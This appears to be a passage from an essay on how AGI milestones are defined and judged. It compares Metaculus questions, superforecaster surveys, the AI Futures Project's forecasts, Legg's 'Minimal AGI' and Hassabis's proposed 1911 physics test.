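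Other criteria have become poor tests for reasons unrelated to ability. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, but companies rarely disclose their data and modern models have probably read more. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considered the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can also identify most chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, since they refuse in a recognisable way. To produce a model that passes, a company would have to build it to impersonate people, which companies have little reason to do. The stricter question also uses APPS, the programming test that Barnett later criticised because wrong answers can pass.

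To count as "unified" under the stricter question, a system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a quiz, or to report its progress and name the parts while it assembles the car. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. That distinction was clear in 2020, but a language model can now call a separate robot controller and describe what the controller is doing. A judge would have to decide whether that is one system or two.

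Critics object that a system could meet all these criteria without being generally intelligent. Every task is short, so an AI might pass them all and still be unable to do a knowledge worker's job, which involves projects lasting weeks. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would find it absurd to call the system that meets the criteria AGI. The criteria could also be too strict. An AI that could do all office work would transform the economy, but the question would stay open if the AI could not control a robot well enough to build a model car.

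A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much forecasts depend on the definition of AGI. One of its questions resembled the stricter Metaculus question, with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the robot. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave a median date of 2060. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much as that would. The survey group was different and larger, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that superforecasters considered the list of tests much easier than AGI in the economic sense.

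### Who decides

The same tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. This avoids relying on outdated benchmarks, because Bostrom can consider whatever evidence is available at the time. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. But these forecasts depend on Bostrom as well as on progress in AI, and he may change his standard, decline to answer or die before AGI arrives.

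Metaculus's stricter question can resolve in three ways: a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. The second option would let a company that could benefit from the announcement settle the question. One Manifold trader refused to bet on a similar market because it relied on "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased. A panel that both sides approve, as in the Marcus–Brundage bet, reduces that problem, but matters of taste remain subjective. Even in the image bet, ten graders split evenly over whether a llama had a bell on its tail.

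Cotra delegated much of her scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which also disagreed. One task was to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable's verdict was that an AI had probably done this without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that it had not happened yet. Cotra called the result unclear because an AI might manage it only with more setup and computing than anyone would pay for. The same evidence might count as a success under the Marcus–Brundage rules, since the judges ask what is feasible and may assume a budget of $1 million. Metaculus would more likely require a demonstration. Forecasters therefore need to say whether an AI must have done the task or only needs to be able to do it.

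Cotra also warned that she had picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Training and resolution criteria both work best when a computer can check the answer, so anyone using a list of only objective tests will tend to declare AGI too early. A list that includes Pulitzers and Oscars needs judges who can set aside their own preferences. Blind comparison would help with this: the panel could mix AI screenplays with unpublished human ones and ask professional readers to rank them without knowing which are which.

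### Milestones that ignore technique

Other forecasters define the milestone by what AI would replace. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, predicted a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because METR, which measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

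This definition avoids arguments about harnesses and unified systems, because the company can use whatever works. It also describes an ability that would matter a great deal. But it concerns a choice that no company is likely to face, and only insiders could say confidently which option their company would choose, so outsiders have to rely on proxies.

An earlier forecast from the same group shows how difficult that is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They had based their estimate on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, but conceded that nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's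 engineers, and to assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. For example, if uplift starts at 1.5, three doublings raise 0.5 to 4, giving an uplift of 5. The forecast then depends on what uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and on companies measuring their productivity accurately.

If an AI researcher of this kind arrives in 2027, we will learn little from its arrival about whether scaling was enough. The company could have used a new architecture, a new training method or thousands of small refinements. A short deadline would normally limit how many new methods can contribute, but less so once AI speeds up research. At twice the historical pace, researchers would make two years' worth of changes in one year.

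Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive work people can typically do. In 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, he gave AGI a 50% chance within three years. Digg reported in November 2026 that he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at about 65%. His standard is closer to the ordinary meaning of AGI than either Metaculus question because it does not require prize-winning books or model cars. It also places no restriction on method. A judge would still have to decide which abilities are typical and how many odd failures to allow.

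Demis Hassabis proposes a far harder test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal, describes the proposal. Physicists could check the answer against Einstein's equations instead of relying on taste. The judges would still need to agree on how much help to allow, since a prompt asking for a theory in which gravity bends space and time would reveal much of the solution. Someone would also have to remove every later document from the training data, including misdated ones and modern editions of older works with explanatory notes.

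A failure would be hard to interpret. Hardly any physicist alive in 1911 could have derived general relativity, so a system might match most people at most tasks and still fail. It might also fail for lack of data, since there is far less text from before 1911 than today's models learn from. But one advantage of this test over the other milestones is that researchers could run it on models of the same design at several sizes, or on models trained on the same texts with an old and a new method. If only the larger models succeeded, that would be direct evidence about scale.

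For the other finish lines, a forecaster would need a second question about method. Barnett asks one in *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, and its 267 forecasters put the probability of "yes" at 95%. The question is too broad to settle the dispute about scaling, because LeCun and Hassabis could both predict "yes" while disagreeing about whether large foundation models will be a key part of AGI. A "yes" answer would also leave all four readings of Harth's prediction open.
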